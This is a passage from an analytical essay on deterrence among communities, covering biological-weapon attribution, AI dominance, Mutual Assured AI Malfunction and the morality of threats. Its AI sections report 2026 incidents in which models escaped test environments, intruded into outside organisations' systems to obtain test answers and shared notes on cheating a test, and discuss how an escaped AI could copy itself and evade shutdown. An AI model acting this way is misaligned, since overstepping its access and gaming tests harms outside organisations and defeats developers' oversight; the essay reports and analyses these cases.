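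The contaminated-meat story gave foreign governments nobody to retaliate against. Doing nothing would have been a reasonable response to an accident that killed only Soviet citizens, though it would also have meant ignoring an illegal weapons programme. If the leak had killed people in another country, their government might have mistaken it for an attack. Waiting for certainty would have taken thirteen years, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved.

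American investigators had far better access in the third case. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The letters contained Islamist slogans, and many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. Genetic tests soon pointed to a strain that American laboratories used, and the FBI began to look for a suspect in the United States.

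The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man for the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2002 the government publicly called Steven Hatfill, who had worked at an army laboratory, a "person of interest", and in 2008 it settled with him for about $5.8 million. By then investigators had matched rare genetic variants in the anthrax from the letters to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, though more than a hundred people had had access to it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, naming Ivins as the sole culprit. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

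If the United States had retaliated on its first suspicion, it might have bombed Iraq over anthrax letters that an American army scientist probably sent. It did invade Iraq in 2003, and fear of Iraqi anthrax was part of the public case for war, although the government did not present the invasion as retaliation for the letters. The high attribution rate that Lieber and Press found excludes the anthrax letters and the Oregon poisonings because they counted only attacks that killed at least ten people.

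The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled nearly seven years after doctors saw the first known cases in Wuhan, China. Officials first linked the outbreak to a market that sold live wild animals, and many virologists still think the virus passed to people there. Others suspect a leak from a laboratory in the city. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the origin. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin but agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that the argument revived in July 2026 after the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, a leading American health official during the pandemic.

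If the market explanation is right, there was no attacker to punish, though other countries might still have blamed China for allowing the trade. If the virus came from a laboratory, retaliation would have punished China for an accident whose first victims were its own people. The United States does seem to have retaliated in one small way. According to Biberman, Chinese officials suggested that the virus had leaked from an American army laboratory, and the US military reportedly responded by secretly campaigning in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese vaccine. That put Filipinos at risk, although they had no part in the dispute.

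### The best case for deterrence

Supporters of deterrence can point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had biological weapons ready to use but did not use them. The United States had hinted that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein may have believed the threat, though he may also have been saving his weapons for an attack on Baghdad that never came. He also knew that if Iraqi missiles spread a disease during the war, Iraq's responsibility would be obvious.

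Siegmann (2024) writes in *Deterrence without destruction* that the United States, Britain, France and Russia still reserve the right to threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. She thinks this is a mistake, because nuclear deterrence relies on identifying an attacker quickly and because using it against disease could weaken the taboo on nuclear weapons. The need for quick identification is a more serious objection for a secret release than for an attack like the one Iraq might have made.

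Lewis expects better attribution to deter some governments from using biological weapons in secret. Almost every country has agreed to ban these weapons, and most people find them repugnant, so a government that used one would probably want to hide it, even if it would openly admit to a missile strike. Lewis speculates that the chance to attack in secret accounts for about half the motive for pursuing biological weapons, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that. He estimates that it would reduce such activity by 10 to 25 per cent. It would not deter a government that attacked openly, or terrorists who wanted the credit.

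Russia's recent behaviour may reflect this kind of fear. In *How the US and Europe can deter and respond*, Dickinson, Arick and Lander Finch (2025) expect Russia to keep using chemical weapons in Europe but think it less likely to use biological ones. However, Russia may simply find chemical weapons more useful.

Genetic attribution is the most promising way to make attackers fear exposure. Microbes pick up small genetic changes as they multiply, so scientists can build a family tree of samples to see which laboratory's stock is closest to the outbreak strain. An engineered microbe may also contain traces of its designer's habits, which researchers are training machine-learning programs to recognise. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency included AI-assisted attribution in its plans in March 2026, hoping to "eliminate the shield of anonymity". Lewis adds that an attacker who escapes today's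 methods still has to worry about better ones in ten years.

Investigators need laboratory samples to compare with the released microbe, and a laboratory with something to hide has no reason to supply them. A match also doesn't show who took the microbe out of the laboratory or whether they meant to. In the anthrax case, a match led to a flask, but investigators still had to work out which of many people had used it.

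The most detailed recent plan is the National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study for the US military. A follow-up, *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026), argues that denial alone is not enough, because even good detection can miss a new disease, and new drugs and vaccines take time to make and distribute. It calls for the United States and its allies to disrupt weapons programmes before anyone uses the weapons, and to reduce rivals' ability to build them, with tools such as export controls, sanctions, visa limits, and cyber operations. It warns that too much pressure could drive programmes further into hiding or hold back useful research.

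Much of what DiEuliis and Giordano call deterrence is restriction. It limits what other people may buy, study and build more than it threatens punishment. A group of powerful states would decide whom to restrict, so it is also not the kind of global restriction a pluralist might accept.

Even the United States may struggle to carry out such a plan. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has moved to shrink or close several offices that deal with unconventional weapons, including an FBI directorate, and that the National Defense University has downsized its centre on weapons of mass destruction.

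A community of five thousand people would be much worse placed. It would have no spies and no large collection of microbes to compare with the one making its people ill. Koblentz wrote that developing a new vaccine for biological defence cost $300 million to $400 million and usually took eight to ten years. A small community would have to buy its vaccines from somebody else.

A community attacked with a pathogen would also have to convince others of who was responsible. Lewis points out that the United States can retaliate alone, so to deter a secret attack it only needs to be able to convince itself. A weak victim has to persuade allies, courts or the public, so it needs stronger evidence that it can show openly. Some of that evidence would be in other communities' laboratories. Biberman cites a count of 69 laboratories, open or planned, for research on the most dangerous pathogens. Only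 one of the 27 countries involved had effective oversight of research that could also be used to make weapons. Genetic attribution would work much better if all fifty communities had to register their strains and let inspectors check them, but that requirement would be another common rule.

Whether neighbours would help may depend on whether the disease is contagious. An anthrax attack on one community would not spread to the others, so they might prefer to stay out of the conflict. They would have good reason to help contain a contagious disease, since it would threaten them all, even if that meant promising not to punish the culprit in exchange for its samples and records.

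## Misaligned AI

Misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, is an awkward case for deterrence because threats that would frighten a community may have no effect on a system it has built. Unlike an escaped pathogen, an escaped AI system might also plan ahead, hide and work against the people trying to stop it.

AI can also endanger other communities while doing exactly what its makers want. One of the fifty communities might use it to attack a neighbour, or might gain such a lead in AI that the other forty-nine could no longer resist. The terms of the deterrence condition, *a × r × L > G*, survive to different degrees in the three cases:

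| | Attack with AI | Decisive lead through AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice that a threat could change | Whether to attack | Whether to seek the lead | How much risk to take in building the system |
| Chance of identifying the culprit (*a*) | Often low | High if the project is large and visible | Low if the developer keeps quiet |
| Retaliation (*r × L*) | Still possible | Possible only until the leader is too strong | Hurts the makers, but may not affect the AI |
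| Gain (*G*) | Whatever the attack wins | Perhaps power over everyone | None from the harm itself |

### Attacks and decisive leads

When a community attacks with AI, somebody has chosen to do harm, so the threat of retaliation can deter the attack much as it deters a missile strike. The main weakness is that the attacker may be hard to identify. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that launch-detecting satellites and nuclear forensics leave a nuclear attacker little hope of staying anonymous. They fear that AI could help create weapons that are much harder to trace, or spread disinformation that hides the culprit. After the AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026, many victims could not identify their attackers.

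A decisive lead in AI would weaken rivals' ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that alone controls superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. Such a state could speed up all its weapons research. It might learn to locate every submarine, find mobile missile launchers on land, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives a first strike. Its rivals would then lose their second-strike capability.

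Waltz thought that a minor power could protect itself with ten hidden warheads. Suppose AI gives an attacker a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten. With a hundred warheads, the chance of destroying them all falls to 37 per cent. Waltz would reply that a 10 per cent chance of losing a city is enough to deter anyone. He would be right for most prizes, but perhaps not for lasting power over everyone else. The chances also may not be independent, since one breakthrough could expose every submarine at once.

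*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls these capabilities speculative. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would take several difficult technical achievements at once. But the paper adds that rivals who believed such an advantage was possible might start a war to prevent it, even if they were wrong.

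Defenders may also struggle to keep up. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery disables them all, but admit that this could start an arms race. Small communities could afford few of these means of retaliation.

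### When a community loses control of its AI

Losing control of an AI system is usually an accident, so a threat can at most make its developers more careful. The threat adds little if the system might kill them anyway. Neighbouring communities have to worry that the developers underestimate the danger or have decided to accept it.

Rivalry may lead governments to accept a high risk of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer asked his colleague Arthur Compton how much risk of igniting the atmosphere they should tolerate, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10 per cent if the alternative was to fall behind. A government that considered defeat by a rival as bad as extinction would prefer even a 90 per cent chance of losing control to certain defeat.

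Somebody could also try to threaten the AI system itself. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence needs an opponent that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to do this. Such an AI would also do badly on the tests of whether a threat can reach a community. If it had copied itself onto computers in twenty communities, it would have no territory of its own, and bombing the computers would mainly hurt their owners. It would have no citizens to protect, and its makers, having lost control of it, could not call it off.

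Threats might deter a misaligned AI with long-term aims, since being shut down would keep it from achieving them, and it might weigh risks more calmly than many human rulers do. But people would need to know its aims to predict what would deter it, and they would have lost control partly because they were wrong about those aims. A threat could also give the system a reason to hide or to act early, as the prospect of a police raid did for Aum Shinrikyo.

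Destroying an escaped system may also be impossible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to an AI that spreads by itself, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude or shutting down the internet. Barnett thinks even these responses might fail. They would also do great damage to communities that had no part in the release.

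People can lose control of AI even if no AI escapes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe businesses and armies handing one decision after another to AI because competitors that do so get ahead, until switching it off would ruin the economy. No single step would be an obvious time for a neighbouring community to make a threat.

### AI agents that left their tests

Several incidents in 2026 showed, on a small scale, how AI can harm outsiders when nobody has chosen the harm. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. The following week, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, whose hacking skills it had been testing with some safeguards turned off in what it considered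 a highly isolated environment. The models escaped and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest dating from April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) describes further cases that Britain's AI safety institute and OpenAI disclosed on the same day in August.

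Not all of these incidents show misalignment. OpenAI's models pursued a high test score in ways that nobody at the company wanted, which fits the definition fairly well. Anthropic argues that its cases were closer to an operational failure, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Even so, its oldest model kept attacking after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, while its newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

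The damage was far from catastrophic, and although the incidents crossed from one organisation to another, they may not have crossed national borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have headquarters in the United States, and Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had entered. But an agent with internet access could have reached a foreign computer just as easily.

The threat of retaliation could have done little to prevent these incidents. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, so a threat could only have led the company to isolate its tests better. In Anthropic's case *a*, the chance of identification, was close to zero until the company came forward. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions before hearing about them in late July. Anthropic had started searching two days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI's admission had brought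 ruinous retaliation, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to look.

Governments responded by demanding information and proposing rules. The European Union's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

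Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, but this duty would not cover structured testing, where the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents began. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

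The EU can fine a company because the company wants to do business under EU law. The fifty communities would have no comparable authority over them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want states to act before a dangerous AI system exists. Under their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published the plan.

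Rivals have a reason to sabotage a state's project to build a vastly superior AI whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. They would be at the state's mercy if it kept control of the AI, and in danger along with everyone else if it lost control. They can therefore favor stopping the project without agreeing on which outcome is more likely.

The clearest warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

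A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could respond in steps:

1. It spies on the developers' communications, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly sabotages the project, for example by making a training run produce a disappointing model.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks data centres or power plants physically.
5. It attacks many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

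Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think the projects are very hard to protect. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree on the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They describe this as a temporary standoff while states work out better ways to check on one another.

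Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise this difference when answering critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say MAIM relies on neither retaliation nor attribution, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare the idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Such strikes are preventive attacks, and MAIM needs rivals to be ready to carry them out while a project is still being developed. Sagan thought nuclear deterrence would be safe only if rivals refrained from attacking while a state was building its first weapons.

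Most of the scheme is also deterrence by denial, since sabotage mainly takes away what the project would have gained. That makes it much more demanding than Waltz's version of deterrence, in which even a small chance of losing several cities can outweigh almost any prize. Sabotage that threatens only the project has to be very likely to succeed. If AI dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10, the state should go ahead unless its rivals have more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If dominance is worth 1,000, they need more than a 99 per cent chance.

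Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, similarly object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the state did try, because rivals could steer it away from the riskiest methods, force it to spend money on protection, and infer from its refusal to negotiate that it was hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would continue if it expected the sabotage to escalate.

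Adding punishment helps. If the rivals in the first example also inflicted a loss of 100 whenever they stopped the project, a 45 per cent chance of stopping it would be enough. But that kind of loss comes from the last steps on the list, where sabotage is hardest to distinguish from war.

### Knowing when to strike

Rivals can sabotage a project in time only if they notice it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they often would not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm is easier to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories.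 Spying can also worsen a rivalry, especially since anyone who can watch a project can also steal from it.

A government could make two kinds of mistake. It might sabotage a rival's data centres when the rival was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Or it might miss a breakthrough and find that it could no longer stop its rival. Arnold thinks the second mistake would seem so much worse that a nervous government would prefer to strike on weak evidence. A rival that understood this would have a reason to strike even earlier.

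Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous but blame the race for superintelligence, which they think would lead to sabotage even if nobody had planned for it. MAIM would at least add inspections and regular talks. This is a good argument for choosing MAIM over an unregulated race, but a weaker one for choosing it over global restriction, which would also rely heavily on inspection.

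An incident in 2026 makes Arnold's worry look more serious. That spring, a group of OpenAI's models began exchanging notes on how to cheat in a cybersecurity test, and staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). If developers can miss what their own models are doing, a foreign intelligence agency can easily miss it too.

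Rivals also need to agree on what would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as one red line. David Abecassis, another of their critics, objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They reply that it would take months to years under most projections, and that a red line can be vague and still work. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no country has brought down the American power grid.

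Automating research is gradual and mostly happens out of sight, unlike an attack on a power grid, which everybody can see. Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous research, so a developer that kept a few people involved would fall just outside this definition, even if AI did nearly all the work. Barnett warns that AI companies are racing to automate their research, and that the usual tests of AI often miss important abilities, which makes clear red lines hard to set.

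Fast progress also makes intelligence about rivals go out of date quickly. If the length of the tasks that a rival's models can complete doubles every four months, a six-month-old spy report would understate that length by a factor of nearly three.

### Keeping sabotage limited

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that milder steps, such as cyberattacks and covert sabotage, may stop working. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every mental task. A state close to AGI could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own computers and to catch spies. If this made the milder steps too difficult, rivals would be left with missiles. One side might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the other was training its most advanced model there, which would risk nuclear war.

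They also point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A leader who does not expect sabotage will not be deterred by it, and may see the first attack as the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This conflicts with a supposed advantage of covert sabotage, that the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault. The Iranians took Stuxnet's damage for ordinary faults, so it slowed their nuclear programme without serving as a warning.

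The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. Even if they are right, the builder may not agree. Their comparison with Iran, published in September 2025, is also weaker now, because the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again five months later.

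Patell and Guest would rather make rivals less afraid. They suggest that the United States show it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy other countries, for instance by making commitments that carry a large penalty for breaking them. They warn that a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful, and that a government that meant its promise could be replaced by one that would not keep it. However, they think a rival that was unsure whether a decisive lead was possible would need much less reassurance.

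*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, modeled on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that could ride out an attack would have less reason to strike first. This conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable.

### Whether deterrence could make AI less safe

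Threats meant to prevent dangerous AI might affect what kind of AI states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument that a lasting deterrence regime would make misalignment more likely. States would want AI that could watch their rivals, counter them and win a contest against a powerful opponent. Training for that purpose would reward seeking power, and a system that has learned to seek power over foreigners may also seek it over people in its own country.

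They doubt that the effect is large, because states would train AI to serve their own interests even without MAIM. Deterrence could also delay the most advanced systems and give researchers more time to learn how to align them. They cannot say whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk overall.

The answer probably depends on how states use the delay. If they open their projects to inspection, outsiders have a chance to find mistakes. If they hide the projects to avoid sabotage, fewer people can check them, and the developers may hurry to finish before somebody finds out.

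### From two superpowers to fifty communities

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an overall plan called the Multipolar Strategy, in which several powers would each keep their own AI and compete in ordinary ways while deterring one another from seeking a monopoly. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would act before it succeeded. A pluralist should find the Multipolar Strategy more attractive than a plan in which one state governs everyone else.

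However, the examples Hendrycks and colleagues give mostly concern the United States and China, and wrongful sabotage becomes more likely with more participants. They write that a project can expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a project among fifty communities has to satisfy forty-nine rivals instead of one. Suppose each rival has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and sabotaging it. If rivals judge independently, the project's chance of being wrongly sabotaged that year rises from 2 per cent with one rival to 63 per cent with forty-nine.

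The extra suspicion would have some benefit, because more rivals would be more likely to catch a project that really was dangerous. But the victim of covert sabotage might not know which of the other forty-nine communities was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter without attribution, but an angry victim might still retaliate against the wrong community, and their essay does not discuss this problem. Most of the fifty communities would have weak AI programmes, and Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in that position, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

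MAIM also assumes that dangerous projects are large enough to find. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years and about 410 in five. At the fastest, a single chip would be enough within three years. Once somebody has trained a model, a small cluster of chips can run it.

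Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow AI but probably not halt it for good. Rivals could sabotage large data centres, but algorithms and chips can improve without them. As these improvements add up, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without such data centres.

If computing power is the main driver of AI performance, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, MAIM may remain useful against bids for dominance after it has stopped being useful against accidents. Whoever wants a decisive lead has to stay ahead of everybody else, and will probably need huge data centres as long as computing power helps. Rivals could keep watching those. But loss of control depends on what a system can do, however far it is behind the leader's, so a community with a few hundred chips and no ambition to rule anyone might eventually build something it could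 not control.

The same trend makes global restriction harder, which is Barnett's main concern. Inspectors who look for large data centres would miss small ones too, and Barnett warns that nobody may recognise the point of no return until it has passed. These problems are a reason to restrict early, while the chips are still concentrated in relatively few places, and they do not make deterrence easier.

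Hendrycks and colleagues accept that threats will not work on everyone. Their plan requires states to keep dangerous AI capabilities in the hands of "rational actors". They want governments to control advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and a record of where each chip is. In a pluralist order, somebody would have to decide which of the fifty communities counted as rational. Only those communities would deter one another, and the rest would live under restriction.

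## The morality of threatening other communities

Even if deterrence works and none of the fifty communities ever attacks another, every child in them grows up as a target of another community's weapons. She has threatened nobody, but neighbouring communities rely on her leaders' fear of losing people like her. If this arrangement is just, its defenders should be able to justify it to her once she is old enough to understand it.

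### The hostage objection

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Drivers would take great care, and perhaps no baby would die, but this would still be a wrong way to make roads safe. The political theorist Michael Walzer replied that the comparison goes too far, because the people nuclear weapons threaten, though hostages, lead normal lives.

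Walzer thought it immoral to threaten to kill millions of civilians. Hendrickson recounts in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer nevertheless reluctantly accepted deterrence, because "we threaten evil in order not to do it" and doing it would be so much worse. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) finds this reason puzzling, since a country without nuclear weapons cannot use them. Walzer's defence is stronger if the aim is to stop rivals from using their own nuclear weapons.

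The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez reject this compromise in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They agree that the West had a duty to oppose the Soviet Union, but hold that common morality "excludes the intent to kill innocents" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). *Just Say No*, a critical review in Crisis Magazine, explains that they condemn deterrence even if nobody ever launches a missile, because it involves a conditional intention to murder. Grisez (1982) had already argued that the wrong lies in this intent, and that calling it a lesser evil does not excuse it.

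Their case relies on the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrates it in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) with a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The neighbour happens not to insult him, but most people would think the man about as bad as if he had been insulted and had killed the neighbour.

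A community might try to satisfy the principle by bluffing. McMahan answers that the officers who control the weapons must really be prepared to fire them, and that politicians cannot win an election by promising to bluff. Kavka adds that groups that make decisions collectively tend to be bad at bluffing. So the more say a community's members have over its defence, the harder it is for them to avoid the wrongful intention.

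McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks one argument against it fails, namely that deterrence is wrong because it involves an intention to kill innocent people. If the ban on this intention is absolute, then successful deterrence is as wrong as nuclear war, which even most of the argument's supporters do not seem to believe. America's Catholic bishops, for example, said that nobody may intend to kill the innocent, yet gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". If the ban is not absolute, good enough consequences can outweigh it.

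McMahan also imagines two countries under threat from the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have scruples, so they refuse to decide what they would do, and the enemy senses their doubt. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 90 per cent chance of retaliating if it is, while Incertia has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked and a 50 per cent chance of retaliating. The chance of killing innocent people in retaliation is then 0.9 per cent for Sinceria and 5 per cent for Incertia. Under the principle, only Sinceria is in the wrong, which McMahan finds absurd.

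He would replace it with the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy under which others might do it in one's name. This principle fits the fifty communities better because it applies to voters as well as to the officers who would fire the weapons.

### Kavka's paradox

Kavka considers a defender in a situation that meets four conditions:

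1. The defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and retaliation would kill another million and save nobody. Without a sincere intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected number of deaths is 200,000. Sincerely intending to retaliate lowers the chance to 1 per cent. Even if retaliation is certain to follow an attack, the expected number of deaths is then 1 per cent of two million, or 20,000.

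Kavka argues that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. He assumes that when a great deal of harm and injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided that it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On that assumption, it is right to form the intention to retaliate. But once an attack has happened, the choice is between one million deaths and two million, so it would be wrong to retaliate.

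He explains this by saying that most intentions matter because they lead to the intended act, while a deterrent intention matters because of its effect on someone else. If it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. He admits that real cases may be rare, because bluffing will usually be a promising alternative, although strategists often insist that nuclear deterrence needs a sincere intention.

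A rational and moral leader cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, however firmly she promises herself that she will, because she knows that after an attack she would have conclusive reasons not to. For her threat to be more than a bluff, she would have to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, or hand the weapons to such a person or to a machine. Kavka concludes that it can be right to corrupt oneself deliberately, and wrong for a person already corrupt in this way to reform.

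This is a problem for a pluralist order. Deterrence was attractive partly because a monastic settlement and a gambling town could practise it without sharing any values. But if Kavka is right, the monks might have to find or train a few members willing to kill the gamblers' children even when it would achieve nothing. A community founded on non-violence could not do this without abandoning that principle. It could rely on a neighbour's weapons instead, but then it would be asking the neighbour to make the threat on its behalf.

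### Can retaliation be rational?

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing in 1984 that retaliation can be rational too. He was concerned with what serves a person's aims, and not directly with morality. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- A rational person may choose a whole policy, without asking of each act whether it has the best consequences.
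- A policy of retaliation deters attacks, so it can be rational to adopt it.
- Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
- Retaliation must therefore be rational when the policy requires it, even if by then it only causes harm.

David Lewis, another philosopher, objects in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. MacIntosh also describes a reply by Mark Vorobej, who accepts that people should act on the best policy but points out that the best policy changes. It is best to be ready to retaliate before an attack, but once the attack comes, the threat has failed and it is best to give the policy up. A rational defender can foresee this, so it cannot sincerely intend to retaliate.

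Gauthier largely conceded the point in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He still thought it could be rational to carry out a failed threat as part of a wider policy. A firm that punishes every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on one of them and still do better than if it had never threatened anybody. But the policy has to leave the firm better off even after the loss from a failed threat. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring utter disaster on the agent if carried out.

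For example, suppose threats have brought a community benefits worth 50. If one threat fails and the community loses 5 by imposing a trade boycott, it is still 45 ahead. If it has to start a war and loses 1,000, it is 950 behind. Gauthier's later view therefore supports threatening boycotts much better than threatening mutual destruction. It would also allow a strong community to threaten a weak one with annihilation if the strong community would lose little by carrying out the threat, though this would show at most that the threat was rational, not that it was just.

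Lewis doubts that real nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. After a nuclear attack, a commander could not know that retaliation was useless, because it might destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired or help stop the war. Lewis thinks leaders should intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right to do so, and that this intention would be enough to deter any enemy. His argument is weaker for an irreversible release, because a community that bombed the laboratory behind an epidemic could be fairly sure that this would not stop the disease.

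### People who had no say

A community that retaliates may say it is acting in self-defence. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell derives the right of self-defence from a principle about people who knowingly and wrongfully force someone else to choose between harming them and suffering harm. He argues that the same reasoning can justify some deterrent violence. It would cover violence against a council that ordered an attack, and perhaps against the people who carried it out, but not against a baker who lived nearby or his daughter, because they would not have forced that choice on anyone.

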